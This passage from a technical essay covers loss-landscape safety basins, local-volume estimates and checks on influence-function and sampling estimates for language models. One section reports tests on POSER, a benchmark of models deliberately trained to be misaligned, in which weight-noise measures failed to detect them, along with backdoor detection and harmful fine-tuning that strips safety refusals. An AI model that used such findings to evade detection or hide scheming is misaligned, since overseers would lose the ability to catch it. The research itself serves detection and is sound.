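The score hardly depends on the basin's width because it leaves out the points where S is 100. A model that refuses everything up to α = 0.1 and nothing beyond it would score 100, and so would one whose cutoff is α = 0.4. But how far fine-tuning can safely move the weights depends on that width.

The score also depends on the system prompt, the instructions placed before a conversation. Llama 3 had no default system prompt, so Peng and colleagues gave it Llama 2's. Without any system prompt, Llama 3 scored 81.1, below Llama 2 and Mistral with their own prompts. An older Mistral model scored 20.8 with no system prompt and 85.7 with Llama 2's prompt.

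The VISAGE score was checked against fine-tuning in only two models. After training on harmful examples, Llama 2 answered 85% to 95% of harmful requests and Vicuna answered 89% to 97%, depending on the amount of data. VISAGE ranked the two models correctly, which would happen by chance half the time, but both had lost nearly all their safety. Mixing safe examples into the same training kept the rates at 0.2% and 1.2%. The training data mattered far more than the difference in the models' scores.

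### Why random directions are reassuring

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) compared random directions with others in *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective*. In three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, they found basins in random directions for general knowledge, mathematics and coding as well as for safety. Peng and colleagues had found a basin only for safety, with capabilities declining gradually from the centre. The two teams scaled their perturbations differently, which may explain some of the disagreement.

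Chen and colleagues then searched for the most damaging direction. They found no visible basin there, and every capability collapsed at the smallest distance they plotted. Fine-tuning directions fell between this worst case and random directions. For Qwen2.5-7B, the direction toward the developer's own updated version looked much like a random one. The basin was narrower in the direction of ordinary instruction tuning, and capabilities collapsed rapidly in the direction of harmful fine-tuning.

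Geometry explains how both results can be true. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 to each of 7 billion weights moves the model a total distance of about 250, but only about 0.003 along any one direction chosen in advance. A fine-tuning update of length 1 with a cosine of just 0.02 to that direction moves the model 0.02 along it, almost seven times as far. Random noise therefore tests the average curvature over all directions and can almost entirely miss a few steep ones. When Peng and colleagues tried to plot fine-tuning, random directions were nearly orthogonal to its path, so they used the line from the original to the fine-tuned weights instead.

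Chen and colleagues also derive a guarantee that covers every direction. Let p be the average safety score, between 0 and 1, of copies with noise of standard deviation σ. After any weight change of length D, the average score of the noisy copies is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. For Qwen2.5-7B they report σ = 0.003 and p of at least 0.9. With p = 0.9, the bound falls to 0.5 at D ≈ 0.0038. That is about 65,000 times shorter than the random displacement the model tolerates. A single step of the Adam optimizer with a learning rate of 0.00001 changes each weight by about that amount at first, for a total length of about 0.8, and so leaves the guaranteed region at once.

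They propose widening the basin by adding noise to the weights during training, and report that this made it roughly five times as wide in a model with 0.5 billion parameters. Five times 0.0038 is still only about 0.019. Under noise, the resulting model could hold a basic conversation but did no better than one trained without pretraining, so they suggest using the method during pretraining instead.

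### Local volume

Local volume summarizes robustness to weight changes in one number. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, define it as the probability that randomly initialized weights land in a region around the trained model where behaviour stays nearly the same. In their main experiments, weights count as inside the region if the average divergence from the trained model's predictions stays below a tolerance of 0.01 nats along the whole straight line from the trained weights to them. Local volume measures the region's size at one tolerance, while the local learning coefficient describes how fast such a volume shrinks as the tolerance tightens.

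The simplest estimate of the region's volume draws random directions, measures the distance r to the region's edge in each, and averages rⁿ, where n is the number of weights. This estimate is correct on average but almost always far too small. Suppose the region is an ellipsoid that extends 1 unit in half of its principal directions and 10 units in the other half. In high dimensions, nearly every random direction reaches the edge at r ≈ 1.41, because the short directions largely determine r. A ball with the same volume as the ellipsoid would have a radius of 3.16. For 10 million weights, the estimate is therefore too small by a factor of (3.16/1.41)ⁿ, or about 3.5 million orders of magnitude. The missing volume lies in directions so rare that no realistic sample would include one.

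Scherlis and Belrose improve the estimate by sampling flat directions more often and correcting for this. The probability of overestimating by m orders of magnitude is at most 10⁻ᵐ, so when two methods disagree, the larger value is almost certainly the better one.

This tests the Gaussian picture. If the region were an exact ellipsoid, a single sample would give its exact volume when the full Hessian was used to choose the direction. In a network with 4,810 weights, a damped version of the full Hessian gave almost the same result as uniform sampling. Using only the Hessian's diagonal, or the squared-gradient averages that Adam already stores, gave much larger and therefore more accurate estimates. Scherlis and Belrose suspect that the directions that look flattest at the centre are slightly misaligned with those in which the region extends furthest.

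The estimated probability for Pythia-31M is about 1 in 10 to the power of 360 million, though nobody knows the true value. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) accepts that the straight-line requirement underestimates a basin's volume, but defends the measure because it is easy to compute and may be more meaningful than the true volume, which could be infinite.

When Scherlis and Belrose varied the tolerance, the estimated volume scaled as the tolerance to a power of about n/2, as it would for a parabola with no flat directions. This is weak evidence that the network has no flat directions, because the estimate could scale this way even if many directions were flat. In most random directions the curved part dominates, so r grows like the square root of the tolerance and rⁿ has the exponent n/2.

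The measure did detect one kind of hidden problem. An image classifier trained to do badly on a held-out set of images ended with a smaller local volume than a normal classifier, even on data that did not include those images. But its volume was larger for much of training and became smaller only around step 30,000.

### A test on misaligned models

Scherlis and Belrose hoped that local volume could eventually help detect scheming or backdoors. Later in 2025, their research group, EleutherAI, tested this on POSER, a benchmark of models deliberately trained to be aligned or misaligned. The researchers thought that a model that reasons strategically might change its behaviour more when noise disturbs its weights, which would give it a smaller local volume.

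For comparison, the researchers added random noise to the activations of one layer, a method that had worked well in the original POSER study and worked again here. Under strong noise, the misaligned models' predictions changed more than the aligned models' did. The researchers expected the same from weight noise, but the misaligned models changed slightly less on average, and neither larger nor smaller changes reliably identified them. Restricting the weight noise to the same layer did not help, and neither did using the same measure of change for both methods.

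They also tried to detect individual inputs on which a model behaves abnormally. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal input gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen normal one, averaged over eight to ten datasets. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Detection score |
|---|---|
| Activations, compared with their nearest neighbours | 0.762 |
| Activations, distance from the trusted average | 0.741 |
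| Distances to the edge in a fixed set of weight directions | 0.572 |
| Small local volume | 0.380 |

A small local volume thus indicated a normal input more often than an abnormal one. EleutherAI dropped this line of research and turned to data attribution, reasoning that people can interpret training examples but not individual weights.

Perturbing weights can still reveal abnormal behaviour if the analyst records more than the total change. Lyons Keenan and colleagues detected a backdoor by measuring how the losses on suspect and trusted examples rose and fell together across sampled weights. Local volume reduces all of those changes to one size, so it does not show which examples' losses changed together.

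## Checks to run before relying on a cheap estimate

A developer who can't retrain a model for every question can usually make a few exact measurements, and some checks don't need any. The checks below start with those that can show soonest whether to rely on the estimate. For example, if a linear prediction fails for a change as large as the planned one, improving the sampler behind it won't help.

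| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| State the quantity, the change and the kind of claim | An estimate that answers a different question | Errors in the estimate itself |
| Compare predicted and actual effects at several sizes | A wrong slope, or a response that bends | Errors for items outside the test |
| Vary damping, localization and temperature | A conclusion that holds only for some settings | Errors common to all settings |
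| Test the samples | Chains that disagree, too few draws, broken models | A bias that all chains share |
| Measure random items exactly, including low-ranked ones | Missed items, if they are common | Rare items, and groups that matter only together |

### State the claim

Suppose a developer says that stories about evil AIs caused a model to blackmail people. This could mean that giving the stories slightly more weight would make a certain blackmailing reply more probable, an effect that an influence function estimates. It could also mean that a model pretrained without the stories would blackmail in fewer than 10% of tests, which no derivative at the trained weights measures directly. The developer should therefore specify the quantity (a log-probability or a rate), the change (which documents, how much less weight, and whether before or after pretraining), and the smallest effect that would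 alter the decision.

The accuracy that the estimate needs depends on the kind of claim:

- A claim about ranking might be that these 100 documents are the ones most worth reading. Only the order of the estimates matters, and a wrong entry costs only a reviewer's time.
- A claim about size might be that removing the documents will halve the blackmail rate. The estimate now has to be right in absolute terms, and for complete removal.
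- A claim about absence might be that no other documents matter. This requires an upper limit on the effect of every document left off the list, alone and in groups.

An estimate can be accurate enough to rank heads or documents by importance but not to show that the unlisted ones don't matter. In GPT-2, attribution patching found 19 of the 20 most important heads for the name task. That is an excellent ranking, but it would have been wrong to conclude that no other heads mattered. Small errors also add up. If 1,000 unlisted documents each add 0.001 to a log-probability, together they add about 1, although an error of 0.001 per document would hardly affect the ranking.

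### Compare prediction and outcome at several sizes

The table shows such a comparison for the one-weight loss w⁴. As before, t = 10,000 and γ = 1, and the new data add −hw to the loss. The last two columns give each prediction divided by the actual shift in the posterior average of w.

| h | Actual shift | Linear response from the true posterior ÷ actual | Damped influence function ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|
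| 0.0001 | 0.0034 | 1.00 | 297 |
| 0.001 | 0.032 | 1.04 | 310 |
| 0.01 | 0.132 | 2.6 | 760 |
| 0.1 | 0.292 | 11.5 | 3,400 |

Both predictions get worse as h grows. As h shrinks, the ratio for linear response approaches 1, so its slope is right and its error comes only from extrapolating. The ratio for the influence function levels off near 297, which means its slope is wrong and its prediction stays wrong even for very small changes. An analyst who needs the size of the shift to within 5% could use linear response up to about h = 0.001, but would have to measure the effect of larger changes.

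Noise limits how small the test changes can be. At h = 0.0001, the average shifts by 0.0034, while individual draws have a spread of 0.058. Measuring that shift to within 5% would take nearly 120,000 independent draws, compared with about 1,100 at h = 0.001. Differences between random seeds similarly limit tests that involve retraining.

The comparison should also include the full change, because smaller changes can be falsely reassuring. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024) give an example from ordinary linear regression in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*. They generated 1,000 points around a line with slope −1 and added one point at x = y = 1,000,000. That point pulls the fitted slope up to almost 1, and removing it returns the slope to about −1.

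The influence score of a point in linear regression is its residual (its vertical distance from the fitted line) times a term that measures how much its position can tilt the line. The line passes within about 0.002 of the outlier, so the outlier's score is only about 2 × 10⁻⁹, and roughly a fifth of the ordinary points have higher scores. The loss is exactly quadratic here, so the whole error comes from extrapolating from a small change in the point's weight to its removal. The slope is still 0.999998 after 99.9% of the outlier's weight is removed, and it reaches zero only when a billionth of the weight is left. Tests that removed 10%, 50% and 99.9% of the weight would all have confirmed the wrong prediction.

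*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* estimated the quartic coefficient in Pythia-1B at radii of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. The median ratios of the estimates at the other two radii to the estimate at 0.1 were 1.000 and 0.998, so the estimate barely depended on the radius within that range.

### Vary damping, localization and temperature

The analyst has to choose the damping for an influence function, and a pull γ and a value of t, which acts as an inverse temperature, for a sampled estimate. If a conclusion changes when the analyst varies these settings, it depends on them and not only on the model. The table shows the predicted slope d⟨w⟩/dh for the same w⁴ loss.

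| t | γ | Damped influence function | Perfect sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 33.7 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 33.1 |
| 40,000 | 1 | 40,000 | 67.5 |
| 40,000 | 4 | 10,000 | 67.3 |

Making the damping γ ten times as large reduces the influence function's slope to a tenth, which shows that the slope came from the damping and not the data. The same change barely affects the sampled slope, but making t four times as large doubles it.

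Comparing the first and last rows also tests whether the loss is a parabola. On a parabola with curvature κ, both methods give the slope 1/(κ + γ/t), so multiplying t and γ by the same number leaves the slope unchanged. Here the sampled slope doubles, so the loss cannot be a parabola at that scale. Ji and colleagues derive a similar rule for the learning-coefficient estimate, in which multiplying t and γ by four leaves the parabola's contribution unchanged and cuts the leading correction to a quarter.

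Estimates on real networks also depend on the settings. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, the estimated learning coefficient of one trained model varied log-linearly with γ at several step sizes, so it did not settle in any range of γ. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* varied γ from 0.01 to 1,000,000 and the inverse temperature from 10 to 10,000. The correlation with leave-one-out retraining changed smoothly across the sweep, so at least the best settings were not an isolated point.

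Choosing the right settings is harder. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) notes that tuning attribution methods takes an unusual amount of computation, since scoring each setting normally requires retraining models. It also cites earlier work in which stronger regularization brought influence estimates closer to the actual effects. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* repeated its comparison with retraining at five damping values from 0.005 to 0.1, which is more informative than a result at a single tuned value. A developer who tunes the settings should choose them on one set of exact measurements and report the accuracy on another.

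Stable results can still be wrong. The sampled slope changed by only 2% when γ rose from 1 to 10, but linear response was 11.5 times too high at h = 0.1.

### Test the samples

Researchers usually run several chains and check whether they agree. The standard statistic, R̂, compares the variance of all the pooled draws with the average variance within each chain. R̂ is close to 1 when the chains have explored the same distribution, and it rises when each has stayed in a different region, because the pooled variance is then larger.

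*Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* (Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues, 2019) recommends at least four chains and an R̂ below 1.01 instead of the older limit of 1.1. The traditional R̂ formula missed simulated failures in which one of four chains had only a third of the others' variance. The paper's version catches such cases because it replaces the draws with their ranks and also compares the chains' spread.

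They also recommend an effective sample size above 400. This is the number of independent draws that would be as informative as the correlated draws from the chains. The minimum is meant to make error estimates stable for a single average, and ranking many documents requires a larger one. With 400 independent draws, the sampled correlation between two unrelated losses has a standard error of about 0.05. Among a million irrelevant documents, the highest correlation could reach about 0.24 by chance, which might rank some of them above documents that do have an effect.

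R̂ works best when the chains start far apart, but SGLD chains for a localized posterior normally all start at the trained weights, w₀. They can therefore agree simply because they have barely moved. *A Basin-Selection Perspective* warns that very small steps can freeze the sampler and give a learning coefficient near zero. Starting some chains away from w₀ would make agreement more informative.

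Even well-mixed chains can share a bias. Suppose that, on a parabola, the correct variance in one direction is 1/K₀, where K₀ = tκ + γ, and the step size is ε = 2/K₀. The deterministic part of the SGLD step then returns the weight exactly to the centre, and the noise moves it to a random position with variance 2/K₀. Each draw is independent of the last, so the effective sample size equals the number of draws, and R̂ is 1. Yet the variance is twice the correct value, and so is any susceptibility that depends on this direction. More chains would give the same wrong values. Elliott and Murfet cite a proof that the bias of SGLD does not vanish when the step size stays constant.

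Changing the step size reveals this error. Halving the step size reduces the variance from 2 to 1.33 times the correct value, and halving it again reduces the variance to 1.14 times. Testing the sampler on a model with a known answer, such as a deep linear network, can also reveal a shared bias, although the bias may differ in the model of interest.

An error estimate computed from the same draws as the result it describes can fail for the same reasons as that result. Vehtari and Bockting (2026) warn of this in *When can we trust Bayesian cross-validation computation?*, which studies how well posterior draws predict the effect of leaving out part of the data. They therefore add separate checks on whether to trust the error estimate. Refitting the model for each omitted part, which researchers usually treat as the gold standard, also went wrong in some cases, but the checks flagged them.

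Influence scores estimated from the same draws tend to have correlated errors, so adding them up as if the errors were independent makes the total look too certain. For 500 scores with equal standard errors and a pairwise error correlation of 0.1, the standard error of the sum is about seven times what the independent formula gives.

### Reweighted draws and broken models

Draws from the original posterior can also test a finite change in the data without running new chains. The analyst gives each draw a weight proportional to exp(−thΔL), which turns an average over the old posterior into an average over the new one. This avoids the straight-line assumption, but it fails if a few draws receive nearly all the weight. For the w⁴ loss, 4,000 independent draws have an effective sample size of about 3,000 at h = 0.001 but only about 8 at h = 0.01. At h = 0.1, almost none of the draws lie where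 the new posterior is concentrated.

The Pareto diagnostic k̂ helps detect such failures by measuring how heavy the tail of the largest weights is. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) found that estimates were very stable when k̂ was below 1/3 and still useful up to about 0.7. Above 0.7, the estimates converged too slowly to be practical and their error estimates were unreliable. The paper also recommends computing k̂ for each weight multiplied by the quantity of interest, because that product can have a heavy tail even when the weights alone do not.

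A low k̂ may only mean that the reweighting changed very little. In Pythia-1B, Ji and colleagues used importance weights to turn draws from the Gaussian prior into draws from the posterior. The importance weights passed the diagnostics only when t times the spread of the divergence was below about 1. The calculation was then sound, but the posterior was still close to the prior because the data had constrained the model's weights very little.

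An analyst can check whether the sampled networks still behave like the trained one by running some of them on ordinary inputs and recording their loss, accuracy and divergence from the original predictions. None of the diagnostics above shows this. The check would have exposed the SGLD chains in Pythia-1B that moved the weights by several times their typical size.

### Make exact spot checks

Measuring the top-ranked items exactly catches false alarms, but it can miss a false all-clear. If an analyst removes the flagged data, refits the model and sees no change in the conclusion, removing other data might still change it.

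Huang and colleagues show how influence scores can miss a group of points that reverses the sign of a slope. Their example has 1,000 points around a line of slope −1 and a distant cluster of ten. The cluster raises the overall slope to 0.52, and removing all ten points brings it back to −0.99. The ten points ranked most influential by these scores included some from the cluster and some from the rest. Refitting without them left the slope positive, so an analyst would have wrongly called that result robust. Scores based on the exact effect of removing each point alone also failed, because the slope changes little while the other nine remain.

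A greedy method found the whole cluster by repeatedly removing the most influential point, refitting the model and recalculating the scores. The version that uses exact single-point effects worked in all of Huang and colleagues' realistic tests, although it can fail on adversarial examples. A developer could approximate this for a language model by removing one group of documents, training further and scoring the rest again.

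Some exact checks should therefore go to items that the estimate calls unimportant. If a share π of those items actually matter, the chance that n random checks all come out clean is (1 − π)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for π gives the 95% upper bound on the share of missed items. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the same formula for drug trials in which no patient has a side effect:

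π = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Random checks, all clean | 95% upper bound on the share of missed items |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For more than about 30 checks, the bound is close to 3/n, which *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* calls the rule of three. One miss among 60 checks raises the bound from 4.9% to 7.7%. The analyst must choose the items at random and decide beforehand how large an effect counts as a miss. The checks must also be reliable. If each one detects a miss only 80% of the time, the bound for 60 clean checks rises from 4.9% to 6.1%.

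Sixty random checks can all come back clean even when some estimates are bad. In Pythia-410M, 3% of the estimates that the reliability score left unflagged were bad, and 60 random checks would have missed all of them about one time in six. In a layer with 14,336 neurons, an upper bound of 4.9% on the share missed still allows about 700 missed neurons. If only one neuron matters, 60 random checks have a 0.4% chance of including it. Random checks can therefore support the claim that the estimate rarely misses anything, but not the claim that nothing else matters.

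It makes sense to run additional checks where the estimate is most likely to fail, such as on saturated attention heads or unusual documents. These checks don't count toward the bound, because the analyst didn't choose them at random.

A claim that no important component was missed needs an upper limit on the largest missed effect, such as the one Kramár and colleagues obtain by patching random subsets of components. Their null hypothesis is that some component outside the shortlist has an effect of at least θ, and they look for the smallest θ for which the measurements reject it. This test can still miss components that compensate for one another. Removing whole groups together can reveal them, if the analyst chooses the right groups.

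Misleading gradients can make an image classifier look robust when it isn't. A classifier is robust if small changes to an image cannot make it give a wrong answer, and researchers commonly test this by using gradients to search for such changes. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven relied on gradients that gave the search no useful direction. Better tests defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. The paper also listed warning signs, such as a search that does no better when it may make larger changes, but *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) found a case that the list misses. Gradients can also mislead by accident. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), rounding errors produced zero gradients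 in classifiers of marks on ballots. Researchers now combine several search methods and plot accuracy over a range of sizes of change. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) found that varying this size moved 17 of 20 classifiers of small photographs by at least five places in one ranking. It measures each search against the best result from a large pool of methods, which can expose a weak search but cannot prove that no stronger one exists.
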